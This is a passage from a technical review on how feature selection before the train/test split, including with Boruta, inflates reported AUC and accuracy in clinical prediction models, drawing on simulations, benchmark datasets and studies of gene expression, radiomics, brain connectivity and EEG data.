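As the researcher keeps more features, the bias first rises and then falls. Each extra noise feature brings its own chance difference, which adds to the bias, but later additions have smaller differences and mostly add noise. In this model the bias peaks when the researcher keeps about a fifth of the candidates, and it disappears when all of them are kept. The breast cancer data of McLachlan and colleagues show the same pattern, although they contain real signal and the researchers used a different learner. The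 leaky error rate was 12 percentage points below the clean one with a single gene and 23 points below it with 64. With all 5,422 genes, both were 37%.

Inflation is smaller when there is a strong real signal. If the model in example A also contains a real feature with an AUC of 0.76, the leaky AUC is 0.855 and the clean AUC is 0.649, an inflation of 0.21 compared with 0.29 without it. With a real feature whose AUC is 0.95, the leaky and clean AUCs are 0.966 and 0.914, an inflation of 0.05. Inflation is worst when a small study has many candidate features and a weak real predictor, which is also when researchers most want help from feature selection.

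### Why Boruta's shadow test does not protect the test AUC

The calculation assumes that the researcher keeps a fixed number of features. Boruta instead keeps features whose importance repeatedly exceeds that of the best shadow feature. This limits how many noise features are kept, but the ones that remain are those with the largest chance differences in the sample, and these are the ones that raise the test AUC.

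Repeating the runs does not help, because every run uses the same patients. If a noise feature happens to be higher among those who died, that difference is the same in every run. A feature that beats the best shadow in 95 of 100 runs therefore differs greatly between the patients in this sample who died and those who survived, but this is not evidence that it will differ in new patients. More runs only make the result for this sample more certain.

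We can roughly estimate how many noise features might pass. Suppose that a dataset has 5,000 features, all noise, and that importance depends only on the size of the chance difference. In any one run, about one feature on average beats the best of the 5,000 shadows. With this many features, Boruta rejects a feature after nineteen straight misses, so a feature survives the first round of rejections if its importance exceeds the lowest of the nineteen runs' highest shadow importances. The expected number of survivors is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/19, or about 3.5. Boruta then drops the rejected features and their shadows, leaving about five shadows instead of 5,000. The survivors beat these nearly every time and will probably be confirmed.

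Published simulations fit this estimate fairly well. Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017), in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, simulated 100 people with 5,000 features, none related to the outcome, and Boruta selected four to five features on average. That is about one in a thousand, which sounds harmless. But if a researcher selected the four most extreme of 5,000 noise features on all 100 patients, the formula above gives a test AUC of about 0.82 after a 70/30 split. (The outcome in the simulation was a continuous quantity, so applying its result to two classes is an extrapolation.)

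Boruta selects a larger share of the noise features when there are few features. In *ShadowVIMP*, Müller, Hornung and colleagues (2026) simulated datasets of 100 patients with 12 noise features, and Boruta selected at least one noise feature in 63% of the datasets. They call its procedure heuristic because it repeats the binomial test after every run without correcting for the repetition. The software's Bonferroni correction does not account for this repetition. In their two designs with 5,000 features, Boruta selected no more than about 0.1% of the noise features, but it selected at least one in 95% of the datasets in one design and 49% in the other.

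The number of noise features wrongly selected also depends on the data. In *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest*, Kursa and Rudnicki (2011) added noise features to four real datasets. In three of them, Boruta wrongly confirmed about two noise features when there were 125 features in total and six when there were 2,000. But when they added 1,000 shuffled genes to data on 38 leukaemia patients, Boruta confirmed none of them in any of 15 repetitions. They attribute the difference to the distribution of the added features. The strong real signal in the leukaemia data may also have helped Boruta avoid confirming shuffled genes. Boruta had confirmed 82 or more genes before the shuffled ones were added and only slightly fewer afterwards, and the shadows of all the confirmed genes stayed in the comparison.

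Leakage would inflate the AUC even if Boruta never confirmed a noise feature, because selection also exaggerates the effects of weak but real features. Suppose a feature truly differs by 0.30 standard deviations between the classes and, in a sample of 200 patients, must have a z above 3 to be selected. In the samples where it is selected, the observed difference averages about 0.50 standard deviations. If the test patients were included in the selection, their data also tend to exaggerate the difference, so the feature looks more useful in the test set than it will be in new patients.

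The genes Boruta selects depend on which patients are in the sample. Kursa (2013), in *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods*, ran Boruta on 30 bootstrap samples from each of four gene-expression datasets. On average, only about 55% of the genes it selected in one sample were genes it selected more often than chance across the samples, and this was the best result of the four methods he compared. The shadow test had also confirmed the other 45%, which may include noise as well as genes with weak but real associations that are selected in only some samples.

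### What the calculation leaves out

Real features are correlated, which can increase or decrease the bias. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) reports that the largest correlations arising by chance depend on the sample size, the number of variables, the number selected and the covariance of the features. If the 1,000 features in example A were 100 sets of ten identical copies, the ten selected features would all be copies of one feature, and the test AUC would fall from 0.79 to about 0.59.

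However, correlation can also make Boruta select more noise features. In the 12-feature simulation by Müller and colleagues, Boruta selected each of four strongly correlated noise features in 34% to 37% of the datasets and each of the eight uncorrelated ones in 5% to 11%. Correlation raises a feature's importance score in a random forest, but Boruta shuffles each shadow separately, which removes the correlation among the shadows and makes the comparison unfair. Fouodo, Kronziel and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests*, found that about 20% of Boruta's selections were false when the features came in tightly correlated blocks of ten, but only 2% when they came in more loosely correlated blocks of fifty. Part of that gap exists because the second design had five times as many true features to find.

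The model is also linear. A random forest can learn curves and combinations of features, so it can fit more kinds of chance patterns. For example, 57 features form 1,596 pairs. But a forest can also give little weight to a feature that adds nothing, which may be why Sharma found less inflation with forests than with logistic regression. That result may not carry over to Boruta, because Sharma selected features with a linear statistic. Boruta selects them by their importance in a forest, so the chance patterns that get a feature selected are the kind that a forest trained on the same features can use.

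Most clinical outcomes are unbalanced. The variance of the difference is then 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients with and without the outcome, and the smaller group contributes most of it. The leptospirosis study, with 32 deaths and 263 survivors, has the same variance as a balanced study of 114 patients. If all 57 of its features had been noise and the researchers had kept the 14 with the largest differences across all 295 patients, the expected test AUC under the formula would have been about 0.70.

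## How large the inflation is in simulations and benchmark datasets

Published measurements of the inflation range from almost nothing to nearly the maximum possible. The experiments differ mainly in their data. Some researchers used pure noise with hundreds of features per patient, while others used ordinary datasets with about a hundred rows per feature.

### Experiments on pure noise

The classic simulation is by Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*. They generated 20 gene-expression profiles of 6,000 random values each and arbitrarily assigned ten to each of two classes. No classifier can do better than guess on new profiles of this kind, so a sound estimate should average ten errors out of 20. They repeated this for many datasets and estimated the error in three ways. The cross-validation was leave-one-out, which tests each profile on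 a model built from the other 19. A review by Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, gives the results:

| How they estimated the error | Errors out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Select genes, train and test on the same 20 profiles | Zero in 98.2% of datasets, never more than one |
| Select genes on all 20, then cross-validate the remaining steps | Zero in 90.2% of datasets |
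| Cross-validate every step, including gene selection | Median 11, range 0 to 20 |

Cross-validating only the steps after feature selection therefore removed very little of the bias, and a researcher who did this would usually have reported a perfect classifier for two classes that did not differ.

Clean estimates from 20 patients are about right on average, but a single one can be badly wrong in either direction, as the range in the last row shows. If the 20 predictions were independent guesses, zero errors would occur about once in a million datasets. But any two of the 20 models share 18 of their 19 training profiles, so their errors tend to occur together.

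Baygin and colleagues give a similar example with 60 cases, half in each class, and 10,000 noise features. Accuracy is 93.3% when the features are selected on all cases and 51.7% when selection and tuning take place inside a nested cross-validation. These figures are an illustration, not a measurement, because Baygin and colleagues wrote the counts of right and wrong predictions by hand for teaching. They are realistic, though. The formula from the previous section gives an expected leaky accuracy of about 91% if the researcher keeps ten of the 10,000 features and 96% if the researcher keeps twenty. (For two equally common classes, the expected accuracy is Φ(separation/2).)

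Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, used far fewer features and varied the number of people from 20 to 1,000. Each dataset had 50 noise features and two equal classes, so the true accuracy was 50%. They tested two modelling procedures. The simpler one kept the ten features with the largest t statistics and fitted a logistic regression. The other used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and selected features by repeatedly dropping the one that contributed least to the classifier. They ran each procedure 50 times at each sample size.

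Selecting features and tuning the model on all the data before ten-fold cross-validation gave an accuracy well above 50%. The bias was largest in the smallest samples but still visible with 1,000 people. For the simpler procedure, the formula gives an expected accuracy of about 81% with 20 people, 65% with 100 and 55% with 1,000. A single train/test split and a nested cross-validation both gave about 50% at every sample size.

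Vabalas and colleagues use "K-fold CV" to mean cross-validation with leakage, so their conclusion that K-fold cross-validation is biased applies only when feature selection and tuning precede the split into folds.

They also repeated the experiment with real signal by shifting ten of the 50 features by half a standard deviation in one class. With ten independent features of this strength, no classifier can be more than about 79% accurate in the population. The clean estimates rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% at around 700 people. The leaky estimates were higher at every size, and often reached 100% with fewer than 60 people. The gap between leaky and clean estimates was smaller than with pure noise, as expected from the calculation in the previous section.

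Leakage may help explain a pattern that Vabalas and colleagues found in 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants, and smaller studies reported higher accuracy (the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70). More training data should normally improve a model, so the opposite trend is suspicious, but it does not prove leakage. Small studies also vary more by chance, and journals may be more likely to publish the high results. Larger studies may also include a wider variety of participants, who are harder to classify.

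### Feature selection compared with tuning

Feature selection and tuning both use the outcomes. Vabalas and colleagues, again using pure noise, separated their effects by moving only one of them at a time inside the cross-validation.

Selecting features on all the data but tuning inside each fold gave accuracy significantly above 50% at every sample size, for both the support vector machine and logistic regression. Selecting features inside each fold but tuning on all the data removed most of the bias. Accuracy was significantly above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes for the support vector machine and at 2% for logistic regression, which is no more than chance would produce.

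The support vector machine was more vulnerable to leaky tuning than logistic regression because its settings control how closely the boundary can fit individual people. Trying more combinations of settings increased the support vector machine's bias but made no clear difference for logistic regression.

Researchers who can repeat only one step in every fold should therefore repeat feature selection. But this ranking comes from procedures that relied heavily on selection, reducing 50 features to about ten. Vabalas and colleagues warn that tuning could matter more in a procedure with little or no feature selection. A boosted-tree model with many settings and a fixed list of 15 predictors would be an example.

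### Benchmark datasets with real signal

Sharma used six public datasets and two synthetic ones, with between 150 and 6,366 rows. Most had few features, so Sharma added 150 to 300 noise features to each and kept the 25 features with the strongest individual relation to the outcome. The clean workflow selected these features using only the 75% of rows used for training, while the leaky workflow used all rows. Both used the same splits and three kinds of model, without tuning.

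Leaky selection raised the AUC by an average of 1.93 points on a scale of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 3.39). The interval is wide because there were only eight datasets and they differed a lot. In the largest, a survey on extramarital affairs with 6,366 rows, the inflation was only 0.35 points. A breast cancer dataset with 569 rows showed none, probably because it already had 30 features, many of them strongly related to the diagnosis. These would have filled most of the 25 places and left little room for noise.

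The noise made some easy tasks much harder. In the iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers, the AUC was 0.991 before Sharma added the noise features. With the noise features, leaky selection inflated the AUC by 4.94 points. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the clean AUC with the noise features must have been about 0.95 or lower. Sharma describes the experiment as a stress test of selection bias, not as a claim about the original datasets, so 1.93 points is not an estimate for a typical study.

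Random forests do not reliably protect against leakage. Sharma found lower inflation with them, but in the Parkinson's blood data of Datta and Miranda Soberanis, which had far more features per patient, the inflation was about as large for a random forest as for a penalised regression.

Sharma's other tests help to identify the cause. Scaling and imputation before the split barely changed the AUC, so preparing the test rows early was not enough to inflate the result in these datasets. Target encoding, which uses the outcome, had a much larger effect. Sharma added a random categorical variable to each dataset and replaced each category with the average outcome of its rows. Doing this before the split added 2.42 points. In a separate test with logistic regression, the inflation was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 with fifty. The same could happen with hospital or diagnosis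 codes that few patients share.

Roth measured feature-selection leakage on ordinary public datasets without adding noise features. Selecting features with a wrapper before the split raised the AUC by an average of 0.001 in 72 datasets of typical dimensions. In 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten rows, the average increase was 0.018, and the increase reached 0.10 in some datasets with about as many features as rows.

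Roth estimates that changing the random seed alone can produce a difference below 0.003, so 0.001 is indistinguishable from zero. The result for high-dimensional data is more informative, but Roth covers it in only a few sentences and names neither the wrapper nor the model. It is therefore hard to say how well either figure applies to Boruta.

### Reporting the best test score

Roth also measured the effect of trying several models on the test data and reporting the best. The leaky workflow tested a random subset of 19 versions of random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees and reported the highest AUC, while the clean one used a single version chosen at random. With ten versions, the leaky workflow's AUC was 0.040 higher on average and higher in 92% of the 2,047 datasets. The average difference was 0.022 with five versions and 0.044 with all 19.

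Only part of this difference is bias, because the model that scores best out of ten on the test data is often better than one picked at random, and that advantage would persist in new patients. In a separate experiment that varied the sample size, the difference fell from 0.115 with 50 rows to 0.039 with 10,000. Roth attributes about nine-tenths of the difference to chance at 2,000 rows but only about a tenth at 10,000, where most of it reflects real differences between the algorithms.

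It is uncertain how much of the 0.040 is due to chance and how much to real differences. To estimate the part due to chance, Roth used the gain from running the same model with ten random seeds and reporting the best result. That gain was 0.045 in one experiment, but in another it was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression. With the lower values, chance would explain less than half of the 0.040.

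The comparison itself also has a problem. When the leaky workflow tests only one version, no selection takes place, so the average difference should be zero. It was −0.021, and the difference was positive in only 20% of the datasets. Chance cannot produce such a consistent difference across 2,047 datasets, although Roth suggests that this is noise. The two workflows must have differed in some other way, and the 0.040 could be off by a similar amount.

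In Roth's results, choosing a model by its test score inflated performance more than feature selection did, whereas Vabalas and colleagues found that feature selection inflated it more than tuning. Differences in the data probably explain most of this disagreement. Vabalas and colleagues discarded about 40 of 50 noise features, sometimes with only 20 people. Most of Roth's datasets had few features to select from, but a researcher can compare ten models on a dataset with any number of features.

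### Why the results differ by a factor of a hundred or more

| Experiment | Rows | Candidate features | Real signal | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | 20 | 6,000 | None | Nearly the maximum (zero errors in 90.2% of datasets) |
| Baygin and colleagues (constructed example) | 60 | 10,000 | None | 42 points of accuracy |
| Vabalas and colleagues, t-test procedure | 20 to 1,000 | 50 | None | From about 31 down to 5 points of accuracy, by the formula |
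| Sharma | 150 to 6,366 | 154 to 450 | Strong in most | 0.019 of AUC on average |
| Roth, high-dimensional datasets | Varied | More than one per ten rows | Varied | 0.018 of AUC on average, up to 0.10 |
| Roth, typical datasets | Varied | Fewer than the rows | Varied | 0.001 of AUC on average |

Some rows give accuracy and others AUC, but this accounts for little of the difference. In example A of the previous section, the leaky AUC of 0.79 corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%, so the inflation is 0.29 in AUC and 0.21 in accuracy.

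The dimensions of the data matter much more. If a researcher has 20 patients and keeps ten of 6,000 noise features, the formula gives a leaky AUC of almost exactly 1, an inflation of 0.50. The median dataset in Roth's collection has 1,901 rows and 18 features. If all 18 were noise and the researcher kept nine, the leaky AUC would be about 0.52, an inflation of 0.02, which is about one-twentieth as large.

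Real signal explains most of the remaining difference, because a model that already ranks most patients correctly gains little from a few chance patterns. If the second dataset also contains one real feature with an AUC of 0.85, the inflation falls from 0.02 to about 0.002, close to what Roth measured.

Inflation also varies widely between datasets, so the overall mean depends on which ones the benchmark included. To estimate how much a particular study is affected, researchers should compare it with datasets of similar dimensions and signal.

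Vabalas and colleagues recommend using the ratio of features to people to judge how much a model is likely to overfit. The ratio is useful, but the number of people matters too. If a researcher keeps ten noise features out of 100 in a sample of 100 people, the formula gives a leaky accuracy of 69%. Keeping ten out of 400 in a sample of 400 gives 64%, although the ratio is one to one in both cases. Roth's cutoff of one feature per ten rows is a way to group datasets and should not be read as a safety limit.

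### Large clinical datasets with few features

Many clinical models are built from thousands of patients and a few dozen features, and leaky selection usually does little harm in such models. Roth found an average inflation of 0.001 in typical datasets, and Sharma found 0.0035 in the largest dataset even after adding 150 noise features. In Example B of the previous section, with 2,000 patients and a useful predictor, the inflation was less than 0.01. For comparison, a test set of 600 patients, half of them with the outcome, gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.04 around an AUC of 0.76. A reviewer should ask for the error to be corrected in such a study but has little reason to dismiss the results because of it.

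Roth nevertheless argues that leakage must be prevented in every dataset, based on a regression of 12,103 measured effects on the number of rows, the number of features and the class balance. Once Roth accounted for the type of experiment, none of the three had a meaningful relation to the inflation.

This is weak support for the claim about feature selection. The regression covered seven experiments, including normalisation, duplicated rows and choosing the best test score, but not feature selection. Roth's average effect for feature selection is 18 times as large in high-dimensional datasets as in typical ones. Roth also treated any effect within 0.02 of zero as practically null in that regression, which would include the average of 0.018 in high-dimensional data.

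There are better reasons to follow the same rule. Selecting features after a single split takes no extra work, and doing so within cross-validation adds only computing time. The benchmarks also provide little direct evidence about hospital data. Roth acknowledges that the collection does not represent medical records, and both Roth and Sharma mostly used random splits of independent rows, whereas a hospital database may contain several admissions of the same patient. Even a small bias can distort a comparison between algorithms.

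Whether a dataset is large enough for the inflation to be negligible also depends on the number of patients in the smaller outcome group, not just the total. In a database of 10,000 patients of whom only 50 had the outcome, chance differences between the groups are as large as in a balanced study of about 200. If a researcher selected ten of 30 noise features using all 10,000 patients, the formula gives an expected test AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.52 if half the patients had the outcome.

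## How large the inflation is in patient data

### Gene expression in tumours

In 2001, Xiong and colleagues reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tissue samples in three cancer datasets with at least 90% accuracy. They searched for those genes using all the samples, then split the samples at random, trained a linear rule on one part and tested it on the other. This is the first of the six workflows described earlier. They averaged the test error over 200 splits. With three genes and 95% of the samples used for training, the average error was 10.7% in a colon cancer dataset and zero in a leukaemia dataset.

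Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, repeated the gene search inside every cross-validation fold. The estimated error rose to about 15% for the colon data (62 samples, 2,000 genes) and 5% for the leukaemia data (72 samples, 7,129 genes).

The inflation in the colon data may be larger than this gap of about four points. The corrected 15% applies to rules with more than seven genes, whereas Xiong and colleagues used three. Ambroise and McLachlan also cut each dataset to 400 genes to save computing time. They chose those genes using all the samples, which they acknowledge leaves a small bias in their corrected figures.

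Leave-one-out cross-validation with the three genes held fixed gave an even lower error for the colon data, 6.5%. The search had used this same error to decide which gene to add next, so the error was bound to be low for the genes it selected.

Ambroise and McLachlan also tried a support vector machine that starts with all the genes and repeatedly drops the least useful ones. Leakage made the estimated error 10 to 15 percentage points too low for the colon data but only two or three points too low for the leukaemia data, where the two classes are easier to separate. Six of the 62 colon samples may be mislabelled, and the estimated bias almost disappeared without them. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that this should not be reassuring, because any set of genes will have an error close to zero if a researcher deletes every sample that is hard to classify.

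They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples, so that no gene had any real relation to them, and repeated the analysis on 20 shuffled datasets. With leakage, the estimated error averaged about 10% with eight genes and close to zero with 128. When they reselected the genes in every fold, the error was between 40% and 45%, about what guessing should give in these data. Because 40 of the 62 samples are tumours, always guessing "tumour" is wrong 35% of the time, and guessing at random in proportion to the classes is wrong 46% of the time.

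*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* found that a fairly large number of publications still had the bias caused by selecting features before setting aside the test set, although it was already well known.

### The 70-gene breast cancer signature

In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a set of 70 genes for predicting which breast cancers would spread. Of the 78 patients they studied, 34 developed metastases within five years and 44 stayed free of disease. Simon compares the study's two error rates for those 44 patients, which were 27% (12 misclassified) without proper cross-validation and 41% (18 misclassified) with full cross-validation. The study limited the number of errors among the other 34 patients in both analyses, so the inflation appears in the disease-free group.

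A difference of six patients measures the bias imprecisely, but it matters clinically because the signature would wrongly place these patients in the high-risk group. Van 't Veer and colleagues reported both estimates, but Simon notes that the 41% appeared only in the supplementary results on a website and that the invalid figure received more attention.

Data from the same 78 patients also show that careful cross-validation cannot remove the bias from a feature list that someone else selected using all the patients. In *On selection biases with prediction rules formed from gene expression data*, Zhu, McLachlan and colleagues (2008) started with the 70 published genes and narrowed them down further, repeating their own selection in every fold. The error with 32 genes was 19%. When they instead reselected the top 70 from all 5,422 genes in every fold before narrowing them down, the error with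 32 genes was 35%. Someone who downloads a dataset containing only the "relevant" features could therefore repeat their own selection correctly in every fold and still report an inflated result.

A follow-up dataset of 295 patients at first included only the 70 signature genes. Starting from those, Zhu and colleagues obtained a lowest error of 8.4%. When the full set of 24,481 genes became available, the lowest error was 13.6%. The gap is hard to interpret because most of the dataset's class labels came from the gene signature itself rather than from patients' outcomes, which gave the 70 genes an advantage unrelated to chance patterns.

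### Features from medical images

Radiomics software turns a scan into hundreds or thousands of numbers that describe the shape, brightness and texture of a tumour. The studies tend to be small because someone often has to outline each tumour by hand. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, collected ten public radiomics datasets and ran ten-fold cross-validation on each, selecting features either once on all the patients or separately in each fold.

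The table lists the datasets from the fewest patients per feature to the most. (Rounding accounts for small discrepancies in the last column.)

| Cancer and type of scan | Patients | Features | Clean AUC | Leaky AUC | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MRI | 100 | 7,105 | 0.854 | 1.000 | 0.146 |
| Glioma, MRI | 51 | 396 | 0.865 | 0.972 | 0.107 |
| Lung, CT (first group) | 183 | 1,004 | 0.621 | 0.770 | 0.149 |
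| Head and neck, CT | 273 | 1,322 | 0.678 | 0.765 | 0.086 |
| Lung, CT (second group) | 211 | 1,004 | 0.725 | 0.855 | 0.130 |
| Lung, CT (third group) | 293 | 1,004 | 0.636 | 0.765 | 0.130 |
| Lung, CT (separate study) | 91 | 242 | 0.811 | 0.872 | 0.061 |
| Thyroid, ultrasound | 768 | 940 | 0.631 | 0.698 | 0.067 |
| Prostate, MRI (separate study) | 260 | 264 | 0.965 | 0.985 | 0.020 |
| Lung, PET | 262 | 117 | 0.646 | 0.687 | 0.041 |

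Leaky selection raised the AUC in all ten datasets, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. In two of the lung cancer groups, leakage made models that were barely better than chance appear usable. The original publication on those patients reported an AUC of 0.66, much closer to the estimates without leakage than to those with it.

The table compares the highest AUC under leaky selection with the highest under clean selection, each taken from many models. Demircioğlu combined seven selection methods with six classifiers and a simple baseline, kept between one and 32 features, and fitted more than 50,000 models. Picking the highest AUC from so many models tends to overstate performance (the winner's curse), so even the clean figures are probably somewhat too high. The inflation column shows how much leakage raises the best AUC found in a wide search, which may differ from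 its effect on a single model chosen in advance.

Demircioğlu also compared the two orders of work for each combination of selection method and classifier. The lasso tended to produce high inflation, especially with logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks. Recursive elimination with a support vector machine produced less, and the average inflation was −0.01 when it was followed by a random forest. Inflation could still be large in a single dataset. In the prostate data, which had 7,105 features, recursive elimination inflated the AUC by 0.07. The leaky model missed six of 80 higher-grade cancers, compared with 26 for the clean model.

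In a more recent study, leakage reversed the conclusion about whether MRI features or clinical variables better predict death within a year. Becker, Neidert and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, started with 1,284 image features from 60 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and kept the 25 most related to the outcome. When they selected features using all 60 patients, the imaging model's AUC was 0.816, compared with 0.708 for a model that used only clinical variables. When they selected features inside each training fold, the imaging model's AUC fell to 0.593, while the clinical model's was nearly unchanged at 0.705.

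The clinical model serves as a control because it had no selection step, so its AUC should not have changed between the two analyses. Becker and colleagues give the same pair of clinical AUCs for death within six months, which may be a copying error. The image features did better for that earlier endpoint, with an AUC of 0.888 in the leaky analysis and 0.815 in the clean one. But only 16 patients died within six months, so each test fold contained three or four deaths, and the difference in AUC between the two analyses ranged from −0.037 to 0.250 across the 15 folds.

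An inflation of 0.22 is probably not typical even for small imaging studies. An unsuitable image-processing setting had reduced most scans to one or two shades of grey, which left many of the texture features almost meaningless. Becker and colleagues point out that this gave the leaky selection unusually many noise features to choose from. When they used only the 42 shape features, which the setting did not affect, the clean AUC for death within a year was 0.763. Leaving out most of the candidate features before looking at any outcomes would have helped more than selecting among them.

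### Brain connectivity

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured leakage in four large collections of brain scans from children, adolescents and young adults. Most of the people scanned were research participants rather than hospital patients, but connectome-based prediction is common in studies of psychiatric illness. A connectome records how strongly the activity in each pair of brain regions is linked. Each pair is a feature, so 268 regions give 35,778 features.

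The researchers selected 5% of the features, fitted a penalised regression and ran five-fold cross-validation 100 times. They predicted each person's age, score on a pattern-completion test called matrix reasoning, and rating for attention problems. Because these are not yes-or-no outcomes, they measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual values, where zero means no predictive ability.

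In a dataset of 424 to 605 people, depending on the outcome, the correlation for attention problems was 0.01 with clean selection and 0.48 with leaky selection. Leakage raised the correlation for matrix reasoning by 0.17, from 0.30, and for age by only 0.03, from 0.80. Attention problems, which the scans could not predict, therefore looked more predictable with leaky selection than matrix reasoning did with clean selection.

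Across all four datasets and three outcomes, leaky selection raised the correlation by between 0.03 and 0.52. The effect was smallest in the largest dataset, which has nearly 8,000 children. But when Rosenblatt and colleagues drew samples of 400 from that dataset, the correlation for matrix reasoning rose by 0.17 to 0.67. The children, scanners and features were the same, so the difference comes from the sample size.

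Most other mistakes mattered less. Placing members of the same family in both the training and test sets had almost no effect, except for a small increase when the sample consisted only of twins. Correcting the whole dataset for differences between scanning sites also had no effect, and removing the influence of covariates from the whole dataset lowered performance. Only duplicating participants inflated performance by a similar amount. When a fifth of them appeared twice, the correlation for attention problems rose by 0.28.

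Leakage also affected which connections appeared to matter. The leaky models' coefficients correlated with those of the clean models at only 0.39 to 0.72. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the leaky model uses one list of features throughout and the clean one uses a different list in every fold. Even so, a researcher who uses the leaky model's coefficients to identify the connections involved in the disorder may be describing chance patterns.

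### Diagnosis from EEG

Shim, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage*, tested a feature selection method that looks safer than it is. They copied it from a study that used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to predict patients' response to an antidepressant. The method draws 100 random subsamples, each with 80% of the people in each group, and runs a t-test on every feature in each subsample. A feature gets one vote each time its p-value is below 0.05, and the researcher keeps the features with enough votes.

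One study used a voting method to select features from recordings of 58 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder and 58 healthy controls. Each feature measured how closely the signals from two electrodes were synchronized in one frequency band. The 45 electrodes formed 990 pairs, which gave 5,940 features across six bands. When the voting used all 116 people before cross-validation, average accuracy was 77% with a support vector machine and 80% with a linear discriminant. When the voting took place inside each fold, both classifiers were about 68% accurate.

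Requiring more votes did not reduce the inflation. With the support vector machine, the inflation was 8.6 percentage points when a feature needed at least 50 votes and 10.0 points when it needed at least 90. This is direct evidence that running Boruta on bootstrap samples of all the patients does not remove the bias.

The selected features also depended heavily on who was in the sample. On average, fewer than 30% of the features selected within a fold were also selected when everyone was included, although each fold left out only a tenth of the people.

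The error is common in this field. A systematic review, *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, found 15 studies that selected features, and all 15 used test data when selecting them.

### Studies with less inflation

The inflation was smaller in a study with several hundred urine samples. In *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome*, Slalmi, Rabbah and colleagues (2026) used public data on 2,578 microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes, with 278 records from people with prostate cancer and 187 labelled as controls. Selecting the top 50 microRNAs on all the records gave an AUC of 0.768, compared with 0.726 when they were selected inside the training folds. The difference was 0.041 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.080).

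The inflation was about as large as the variation in the clean result across random divisions into folds. Over five divisions, the clean AUC ranged from 0.681 to 0.726, and the leakage comparison used the division with the highest value. The comparison is still fair because both analyses used the same folds. But a reader who saw only an AUC of 0.768 from one study and 0.70 from another could not tell whether leakage or the division of the data caused the difference.

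Clean selection also doesn't guarantee that the remaining signal is biological. The laboratory had scanned the samples over 13 calendar months, and in nine of those months all the samples came from the same class. A model's predictions could therefore partly reflect when a sample was scanned. The public data also don't show whether some people supplied more than one sample. If they did, the same person could appear in both training and test folds.

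In *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification*, repeating the selection inside every training fold made almost no difference to the C-index, which extends the AUC to survival times. The C-index fell from 0.916 to 0.910 for boosted trees, from 0.892 to 0.881 for a survival forest and from 0.886 to 0.885 for a penalised regression. These models already ranked patients very well, which left little room for inflation. The researchers had to run this clean analysis to learn that their original figures were nearly right.

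### Weak signal, few patients and many candidates

The studies differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show much about what causes the inflation. Comparisons within a study are more informative. In the connectome data, the features and method were identical for all three outcomes and the people were nearly the same, so comparing the outcomes isolates the effect of signal strength. The inflation was 0.47 for the outcome with no signal and 0.03 for the one with a strong signal.

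Zhu and colleagues found that choosing the number of genes by the lowest cross-validated error made the estimated error eight percentage points too low in the breast cancer data, where outcomes are hard to predict, but only about one point too low in the colon data. In the leukaemia data, where the classes separate easily, they picked the best single gene by its error on 34 test samples. Correcting for that choice raised the error from 2.9% to 5.9%, or from one misclassified sample to two.

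The radiomics table provides the best evidence on the number of candidate features. Datasets with fewer patients per feature tended to have more inflation (correlation −0.72). This result does not depend on the only dataset with more patients than features, since recalculating from the same figures without it gives a correlation of about −0.83. With only ten datasets, however, it is difficult to separate the effect of their dimensions from the effect of the signal. The second prostate dataset had the least inflation and nearly one patient per feature, but its clean AUC was 0.965, so leakage could have added at most 0.035.

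The lung PET dataset had a weak signal and relatively few features (117, for 262 patients). Leakage added only 0.041 to the AUC, although the AUC without leakage was 0.646 and so had plenty of room to rise. The increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.33), but this does not show that the bias was absent. The estimate is twice as large as the significant one for the second prostate dataset, and 262 patients are too few to rule out either no inflation or considerably more.

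Small studies of outcomes that are hard to predict are therefore at the greatest risk, and researchers may not know beforehand how hard an outcome is to predict. In *Evaluation of gene expression-based predictors of lymph node metastasis in bladder cancer*, models separated patients with and without affected lymph nodes almost perfectly in the data used to build them. When the researchers selected features and tuned the models using only the training folds, the best average AUC was 0.57 in one group of patients and 0.67 in the other, and models built in one group failed in the other.

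Subtracting a standard amount does not correct a leaky AUC, because the inflation varies between datasets. Four of the datasets above had leaky AUCs between 0.765 and 0.770, but their clean AUCs were 0.621, 0.636, 0.678 and 0.726, which range from nearly useless to moderately good. A study's leaky AUC therefore gives almost no indication of its clean AUC, and the only way to find the clean AUC is to repeat the feature selection without the test patients.

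### Boruta and ordinary health records

There is little direct evidence about Boruta. None of the comparisons above used it, and there appears to be no published study that compares running Boruta on all the data with running it on the training data alone in ordinary health records, which have a few dozen features such as age, diagnoses and blood tests. Nearly all the evidence from patients comes from gene expression, medical images and brain recordings, where features usually outnumber patients. The benchmarks by Roth and Sharma in the previous section also provide little evidence about hospital data.

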